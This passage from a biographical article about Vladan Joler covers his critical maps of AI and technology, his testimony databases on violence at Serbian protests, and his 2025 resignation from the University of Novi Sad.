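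Their claim about causes is true of some systems but not all. It fits predictive policing, one of their examples, in which software extends the patterns in old police records. But a system that can run experiments can change one thing and see what happens, which is the usual way to tell a cause from a coincidence. AlphaEvolve does something like this when it changes a computer program, runs the new version and builds on the changes that improve the result.

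The claim about unfamiliar situations is better supported. Pasquinelli and Joler point out that self-driving cars had already caused deaths by failing to recognise something new. Yet Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has found in its own analyses that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If the company's figures are right, a car can handle unfamiliar situations badly and still be safer overall than human drivers.

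Pasquinelli and Joler were most nearly right about how hard AI is to explain. They compared it to the steam engine, which was built before anyone had worked out the laws of thermodynamics. Researchers have since learned to trace some of what happens inside large models, but they still can't fully explain how a model arrives at its answers.

Much of the essay is about labour and doesn't depend on these limits. Pasquinelli and Joler argue that training data are a record of human skill, from the drivers whose decisions a self-driving car copies to the scientists who plan experiments, and that companies extract this skill to automate the work. More capable models make that argument more pressing. Pasquinelli and Joler also want to strip AI of its "ideological status" as an intelligent machine. More capable models support that aim less, because it is harder to call something merely an instrument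 when it improves on a method that had stood for decades.

### New Extractivism

Joler made *New Extractivism* (2020) on his own. Digital Earth commissioned it for the publication *Vertical Atlas*. It consists of a map, a video and a manual that explains 33 concepts. Joler draws the large platforms as sources of gravity that pull users in. Each user sits in a cave, as in Plato's allegory of prisoners who mistake shadows for reality. The platform records the user's behaviour and projects personalised content on the walls. Another part of the map places the transatlantic slave trade next to today's worldwide production chains. This is the most allegorical of the maps and the hardest to check, because measurements can't confirm or refute an allegory.

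Joler seems untroubled by that. In a text for Biennale Warszawa, which showed the work in 2022, he called it "one big messy assemblage" and a "semi-coherent picture." The art researcher Anna Fech saw it there. In *What's the "New" in "New Extractivism"?* (2023), she accepts that extraction takes on a new meaning when people become the source of data, but finds nothing unprecedented in the work's aesthetics. She traces them to the critic Jack Burnham, who argued in 1968 that artists should work with systems and relationships rather than objects. Joler had already conceded part of this point in his subtitle, *An Assemblage of Concepts and Allegories*, which presents the work as a combination of existing ideas.

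He used a similar format for a much narrower subject in *Infrastructure of a Migratory Bird* (2022), made with Felix Stalder and Gordan Savičić. It maps the data flows, institutions and money behind a project to return a bird to the wild. According to Joler's website, the City of Zurich bought the work for its art collection in 2023.

### Calculating Empires

By then Joler and Crawford were well into their second large collaboration. Crawford was leading Knowing Machines, an international project on the data used to train AI, and Joler was one of its researchers. *Calculating Empires: A Genealogy of Technology and Power Since 1500* (2023) came out of almost four years of research. The credits list Sarah Ciston as research and design associate, along with five research advisors, but don't show how Joler and Crawford divided their work. In the announcement of *Calculating Empires* on the Knowing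 Machines site, Crawford explains that the Echo map was about technology and space, and this one is about technology and time.

*Calculating Empires* (Crawford and Joler, 2023) is a pair of charts, each more than 12 metres long and three metres high. One covers communication and computation, the other classification and control. The charts trace four patterns across five centuries: colonialism, militarisation, automation and enclosure, which means turning shared resources into private property. They begin in the 1500s because European empires were then expanding along new sea routes while the printing press was changing who could spread information. Crawford and Joler believe that generative AI is part of a comparable upheaval, and that the older one can help people understand it.

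The charts premiered on 23 November 2023 in a dark room at the Osservatorio, Fondazione Prada's exhibition space in Milan. On another floor, Crawford and Joler displayed a dissected Echo, samples of the minerals that go into it and a selection of Amazon's patents, including some for tracking the emotions and health of Echo users. The artist Simon Denny contributed a work based on another Amazon patent, for a cage to hold workers inside a warehouse. As with the Facebook patents, Amazon's patents don't prove that the company built any of this.

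After Milan the work travelled to Berlin, Linz, Tokyo and Paris, among other cities, with dates in Riyadh, Poznań and Johannesburg in 2026. The makers' site lists three major prizes. The first is the European Commission's 2024 S+T+ARTS Grand Prize for artistic exploration, for work combining science, technology and the arts. The second is the Silver Lion at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale. Joler dedicated it to the students of Serbia. La Biennale di Venezia's page for the installation, *Calculating Empires* (2025), lists it in the Arsenale from May to November but doesn't mention the award. The third is the Boghossian Foundation International Prize, for art that improves understanding between cultures. The makers' site dates it to 2024 and Joler's own site to 2025.

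Joler's site also records that a museum acquired the work in 2025, almost certainly the Rijksmuseum Twenthe in Enschede, in the eastern Netherlands. The entry reads "Rijks Museum Nederlands," which could be mistaken for the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, but his biography on the same site names the Twenthe museum. That museum also exhibited the work from September 2024 to February 2025 and again from November 2025.

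Visitors cannot take in all 24 metres of the chart at once, and the text near the top is well above eye level. Crawford and Joler display two large handmade books next to the chart, with the same timelines on semi-transparent pages, so that visitors can study the details up close.

The selection of facts is a more serious problem. Anyone who searches five centuries for colonialism and militarisation will find plenty of both, and a chart of what they found can't show how much they left out. Even the starting date isn't fixed, since La Biennale's description begins with the ninth-century mathematician al-Khwarizmi. According to the announcement of the Milan show, any exhibition on this scale is incomplete and subjective, and the maps will change in response to feedback. That is a reasonable answer about omissions, but it doesn't help visitors decide whether one of two neighbouring entries caused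 the other or they only happened at about the same time. In the Nooscope essay, Joler and Pasquinelli had criticised machine learning for blurring that distinction. Visitors can write their objections in the books with the pencils provided, and Crawford and Joler collect the annotations when each exhibition closes.

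## Resignation from the university in 2025 and present work

Joler dedicated his Silver Lion to students revolting against the Serbian government. Their protests began after the newly renovated canopy of Novi Sad's railway station collapsed on 1 November 2024, killing 16 people. Independent experts and the opposition blamed the collapse on negligence and corruption under the then president, Aleksandar Vučić, according to MIA's *Violence erupts again at protests against government in Serbia* (2025), a report by the German news agency dpa. Students occupied their faculties for months, and the protests became the largest and longest in Serbia since the breakup of Yugoslavia.

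In 2025 Joler worked on two databases of testimony about violence against the protesters. One covers a March protest in Belgrade, and the other covers the night in September that led him to resign.

### The sound on Kralja Milana Street

On 15 March 2025 a few hundred thousand people filled the centre of Belgrade. At seven in the evening they began 15 minutes of silence for the dead. Eleven minutes later something frightened the crowd on Kralja Milana Street, and people ran for the walls on either side. Many of them accused the police of using a sonic weapon, a device that aims intense sound at people. DW's *Serbia protests* (2025) reported three days later that the authorities denied it.

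Six Serbian NGOs asked witnesses to come forward and had received more than 3,000 accounts by noon on 17 March, according to *Suspected use of sound cannon on demonstrations in Belgrade*, an article on the Serbian news site Mašina. Most came through an online questionnaire, which 3,519 people completed in 30 hours.

Joler's website, *Vladan Joler*, lists the resulting database among his works and puts the total at more than 3,500 testimonies in 48 hours. He writes that "we collected" them, but he uses "we" broadly. *CSOs document sonic incident at Belgrade protest demand accountability*, from the Balkan civil society network BCSDN, credits the NGOs with collecting the testimonies and researchers at "Zvuk Labs" (*zvuk* is Serbian for sound) with processing them. Vreme's *Kakva su svedocenja koje su dobile nevladine organizacije* attributes the analysis to professors from a Belgrade faculty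 and from the Academy of Arts in Novi Sad, where Joler still taught. Neither source names him, so his own role is unclear, though he presumably worked on the analysis and design.

As in SHARE Lab's work on email headers, the analysts broke each record into parts they could compare. They divided the area between Terazije and Slavija squares into nine zones and analysed 3,032 testimonies from people who had stood there. They split these into more than 12,000 statements about the sound, other sensations and the consequences. They separated the effects of the stampede, such as injuries from falls, from those of the sound. On the finished website, each dot represents one person's testimony, sorted by place and type of experience.

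Of these witnesses, 2,851 heard a sound. Most compared it to a vehicle, an aircraft or a low hum, and most thought it came from Terazije. Many also felt a rush of air, nausea or a sense that they were about to die.

The police, the army and the intelligence agency BIA all denied ever using sonic weapons in public, according to The Star's *Mystery sound at Serbia protest sparks sonic weapon allegations* (2025), a Reuters report. According to Vreme, the authorities also first denied that Serbia had any such devices, then showed some to journalists a few days later. That reversal damaged their credibility, but it doesn't prove that they used the devices. Vučić said that Russia's security service, the FSB, had sent experts to investigate at Belgrade's request, and that the American FBI would follow. The FSB attributed the sound to fireworks.

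The most detailed later investigation, by Earshot, a non-profit that specialises in audio evidence, contradicts the FSB's conclusion. Earshot first suspected a vortex ring gun, an experimental crowd-control weapon. *Sonic attack on a silent vigil* draws on 3,244 written statements and interviews with 15 witnesses, who listened to a selection of 26 sounds. The witnesses rejected fireworks, running feet and the vortex gun. Seven of the eight who were played a jet engine said it was similar to what they had heard at the vigil. Earshot concluded that the source was "highly likely" an LRAD 450XL, a loudspeaker that projects sound in a narrow beam. An opposition member of parliament had published documents in which the interior ministry asked for seven of these devices, along with a photograph that appears to show one on a police vehicle near the parliament.

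The recordings are the weak point, because Earshot could not find a verifiable trace of the sound in those available. It attributes this to the shape of the beam. In its simulation, a listener in the beam 160 metres away would hear 103 decibels, about as loud as a chainsaw, while someone 18 degrees to the side would hear 60 decibels, the level of normal conversation. A summary of the full report held by CCA, an architecture centre in Montreal, even treats the missing sound as a possible sign of such a device. The beam's shape could explain why a phone at the edge of the street missed the sound, but it explains less well why phones in the middle did, since a beam that reached thousands of people should have reached some of their phones too. However, Earshot measured the background noise from only 11 videos, so a clear recording may still turn up.

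The testimonies have other limits. People chose whether to answer, and those who had been terrified had more reason to do so than those who had noticed nothing, so the finding that 94% heard a sound can't be applied to the whole crowd. The questionnaire also opened a day after the event, when talk of a sound cannon could already have influenced people's memories. Earshot's study is not fully independent of the database either. Its written statements came from CRTA, one of the six NGOs, so the two collections probably overlap a good deal, and only the interviews are clearly new.

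Panic alone might also explain the sound. The encyclopedia article *2025 Belgrade stampede* quotes an eyewitness who saw a "Mexican wave" of fear run down the street from an incident nobody around him could see. A wave of panic would also come from one direction and might sound like something heavy approaching. The best evidence against this explanation comes from people who heard the sound before anyone near them ran, and Earshot's witnesses distinguished it from the noise of the stampede. Fifteen people are a small sample, but their accounts make panic alone less likely.

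The database also provided a way to reach witnesses, since 86% of those who completed the questionnaire left contact details. Vreme reported that by early April Serbian prosecutors had started calling people who had agreed to testify. The NGOs filed a criminal complaint for terrorism and took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, by which time they had more than 4,000 testimonies, according to Connecticut Public's *Like a sound from hell* (2025). The court responded with an interim measure on the use of sonic devices against citizens, which CRTA's *REACTION OF THE EUROPEAN COURT OF HUMAN RIGHTS TO THE SONIC ATTACK* links to the testimonies. The measure was meant to prevent future harm, so it doesn't settle what happened in March.

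### The resignation

Joler gave his reasons for leaving in an interview with Vreme in September 2025. He said professors had been under heavy pressure for nine or ten months. He thought the government had first treated the students as its main problem, then turned on the professors once the students had become popular. He belonged to the Free University, an informal movement of professors, and believed the government had singled it out.

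One dispute was over paperwork. The university had professors teach through online forms, from which, in Joler's view, students learned nothing real. It also required them to certify this teaching by signing worksheets, which the Academy of Arts had not used before. Joler and about 15 colleagues refused because they believed the record would be false and signing it would make them part of the pretence. Staff were also under financial strain. Dubravka Stojanović, a historian at the University of Belgrade, said in Mašina's *Police Crackdown in Novi Sad and the Death of University Autonomy* (2025) that they had gone without pay since February.

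The events of 5 September finally led Joler to resign. In late August, the dean of Novi Sad's Faculty of Philosophy had changed the locks early one morning to end the students' occupation, and riot police had moved in. On the night of 5 September, protesters marched to the faculty, and police drove them off the campus with tear gas, batons and stun grenades.

Accounts differ on how the violence began. The interior ministry said beforehand that it had information about a planned attack on the officers and warned that they would have to respond. dpa cites media reports that unknown people threw objects at the police first, but also the broadcaster N1's report that police forcibly removed thousands of peaceful protesters. Both may be true, since a few people could have thrown objects while most protesters were peaceful. In RFE/RL's *Police In Novi Sad Use Force To Respond To Student Protesters*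 (2025), the police say they were on campus only to restore order after the student sit-ins.

Some of those fleeing the gas took shelter in the rectorate, the university's headquarters. Late that night the police surrounded the building and entered it with the rector, Dejan Madić. Mašina reports that they took everyone inside to the amphitheatre and released them several hours later, but detained three students, including members of the editorial team of a student news site. Joler told Vreme that the rector, smiling all the while, had kept people in a room for three hours with fifty armed men. Joler decided then that he could no longer be part of the system. Mašina's report supports the main points of his account, including the rector's presence and the hours of confinement, but Joler is the only source for the number of officers and the smile.

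The university's faculties took different positions. Before the protest, the office of the dean of Philosophy had appealed for a peaceful gathering and said it expected the police to leave that weekend. The Faculty of Sciences had opened its doors to people fleeing the police, and its dean told the officers through a megaphone that nobody had invited them. The next day its administration criticised the police presence in the building and on campus, and called on all sides to refrain from violence.

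According to Mašina, Serbian law allows police to enter a university only if a dean or rector invites them and lives or property are in danger. Madić's presence may have counted as an invitation, but it is harder to see how people sheltering from tear gas put lives or property in danger.

Joler called his resignation one form of struggle and said he hoped to see the university free again soon. He also argued that artists, researchers and civil groups now had to do work that belonged to the police, prosecutors and courts.

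Later events support his account of pressure on professors, though they don't bear directly on his own case. On 20 November 2025 the university's senate kept Madić in office, even though all the faculties' councils had voted to dismiss him. At the same session it refused a full professorship to Jelena Kleut of the Faculty of Philosophy, who met all the requirements according to Vreme's *Sve bih opet isto uradila*, and she lost her job as a result. Her supporters said this happened because she had backed the student protests, while the education minister denied responsibility and said others had misused the case politically, as N1's *Education minister denies responsibility for Novi Sad University professor* (2026) reported.

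### Testimonies from the campus

The second database, *Testimonies of Police Brutality* (2025), covers the night of 5 to 6 September and is also an art installation. Joler's website credits "various experts and citizens" and describes anonymous accounts of beatings, the use of chemical and pyrotechnic agents, and people being held against their will.

The use of tear gas and stun grenades in Novi Sad is well documented, and the dispute is over whether the police had good reason to use them, whereas in Belgrade investigators had to establish whether anyone had used a weapon at all. Testimony can help in judging particular acts. Mašina describes videos of officers hitting people who were running away, and of one officer pushing an elderly man with a walking aid, who fell and struck his head on the kerb. Accounts that match such footage are strong evidence of excessive force against those people,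 even if others had thrown things earlier.

Anonymity protects witnesses from reprisals but makes it harder for outsiders to question them or check whether two accounts come from the same person. Joler's description of the rectorate implies that he was among those held there and so witnessed part of what the database documents. This makes him a less detached investigator than he was in the SHARE Lab studies, where he worked on other people's data.

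### *Reverse Contradictionary*

Joler's other 2025 project is *Reverse Contradictionary*, a satirical dictionary he wrote with the Slovenian net artist Vuk Ćosić and the artist group IOCOSE. The Yes Men, activists known for impersonating corporate spokesmen, contributed the preface, and the philosopher Slavoj Žižek contributed a blurb. Ćosić and Joler had already worked together on *E-Relevance* (2021), a Council of Europe book about the arts and AI.

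The book consists of invented words, and its target is large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models learn which words tend to follow which from an enormous body of text. According to the book's description, companies are feeding them all of human culture, including private conversations, and the models burn through forests and lakes to produce text based on "statistical mediocrity." Coining words is a neat reply to a machine that learns from existing usage, because a new word has no usage to learn from until people start using it.

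The complaint is only partly right about how these models work. Prediction does pull a model towards common phrasing, but developers also train models by rewarding good answers, which can take them well beyond the average of their training text. A model can also coin words if asked. The objection to taking people's writing without permission doesn't depend on the quality of the models' output. The boiling lakes are satire. Data centres do use a great deal of electricity and water, but the description gives no figures.

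### Work since the resignation

In 2026 Joler was speaking and teaching under the SHARE Foundation's name. Politecnico di Torino's *DAD A+ Spring Lecture Series* lists that affiliation for his 13 April lecture on the cartography and genealogy of AI systems. This confirms that he was still connected with the organisation he co-founded, but not that he was running it.

He returned to Turin in June. POEL's *Invisibility and Resistance Summer School with Vladan Joler* (2026) describes a course at the Politecnico from 15 to 18 June, with Joler as visiting professor. Students, researchers, artists and architects discussed AI as a system that records and shapes behaviour, then made diagrams, texts and sound pieces about ways to resist it. One of their themes was "tactical opacity," or deliberately making oneself hard to read. The visiting professorship was for this four-day course and is not evidence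 of a permanent post in Turin.

The profile *Vladan Joler* from Falling Walls, a science organisation in Berlin, still called him a professor at the University of Novi Sad in September 2026, after his 2025 resignation. His own website called him "Prof. dr." in June 2026 but didn't name a university, so he may have kept the title. As of late 2026, he can accurately be described as an artist, researcher and co-founder of the SHARE Foundation, and a former professor at the University of Novi Sad.

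Joler was hopeful about Serbia when he spoke to the weekly Radar that September, on the day the country learned the date of its next election. In the interview, Jovićević's *Trag krvave ruke ne može da se obriše* (2026), he called the students a fantasy onto which people project their hope for a better future. He said resistance had spread through Serbia as finely as corruption had, and he believed one era was ending and another beginning.

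The election took place on 25 October. By 3 December the Student List, which had grown out of the protests, was rewriting the law on ministries for a new government with at most 20 ministries, according to *Poslanik Studentske liste Mario Reljanović otkrio koliko će ministarsatva imati nova Vlada* (2026). A change of government would not by itself return Joler to his old post, because the university's senate also has a say in who becomes a professor there, as Kleut's case showed.
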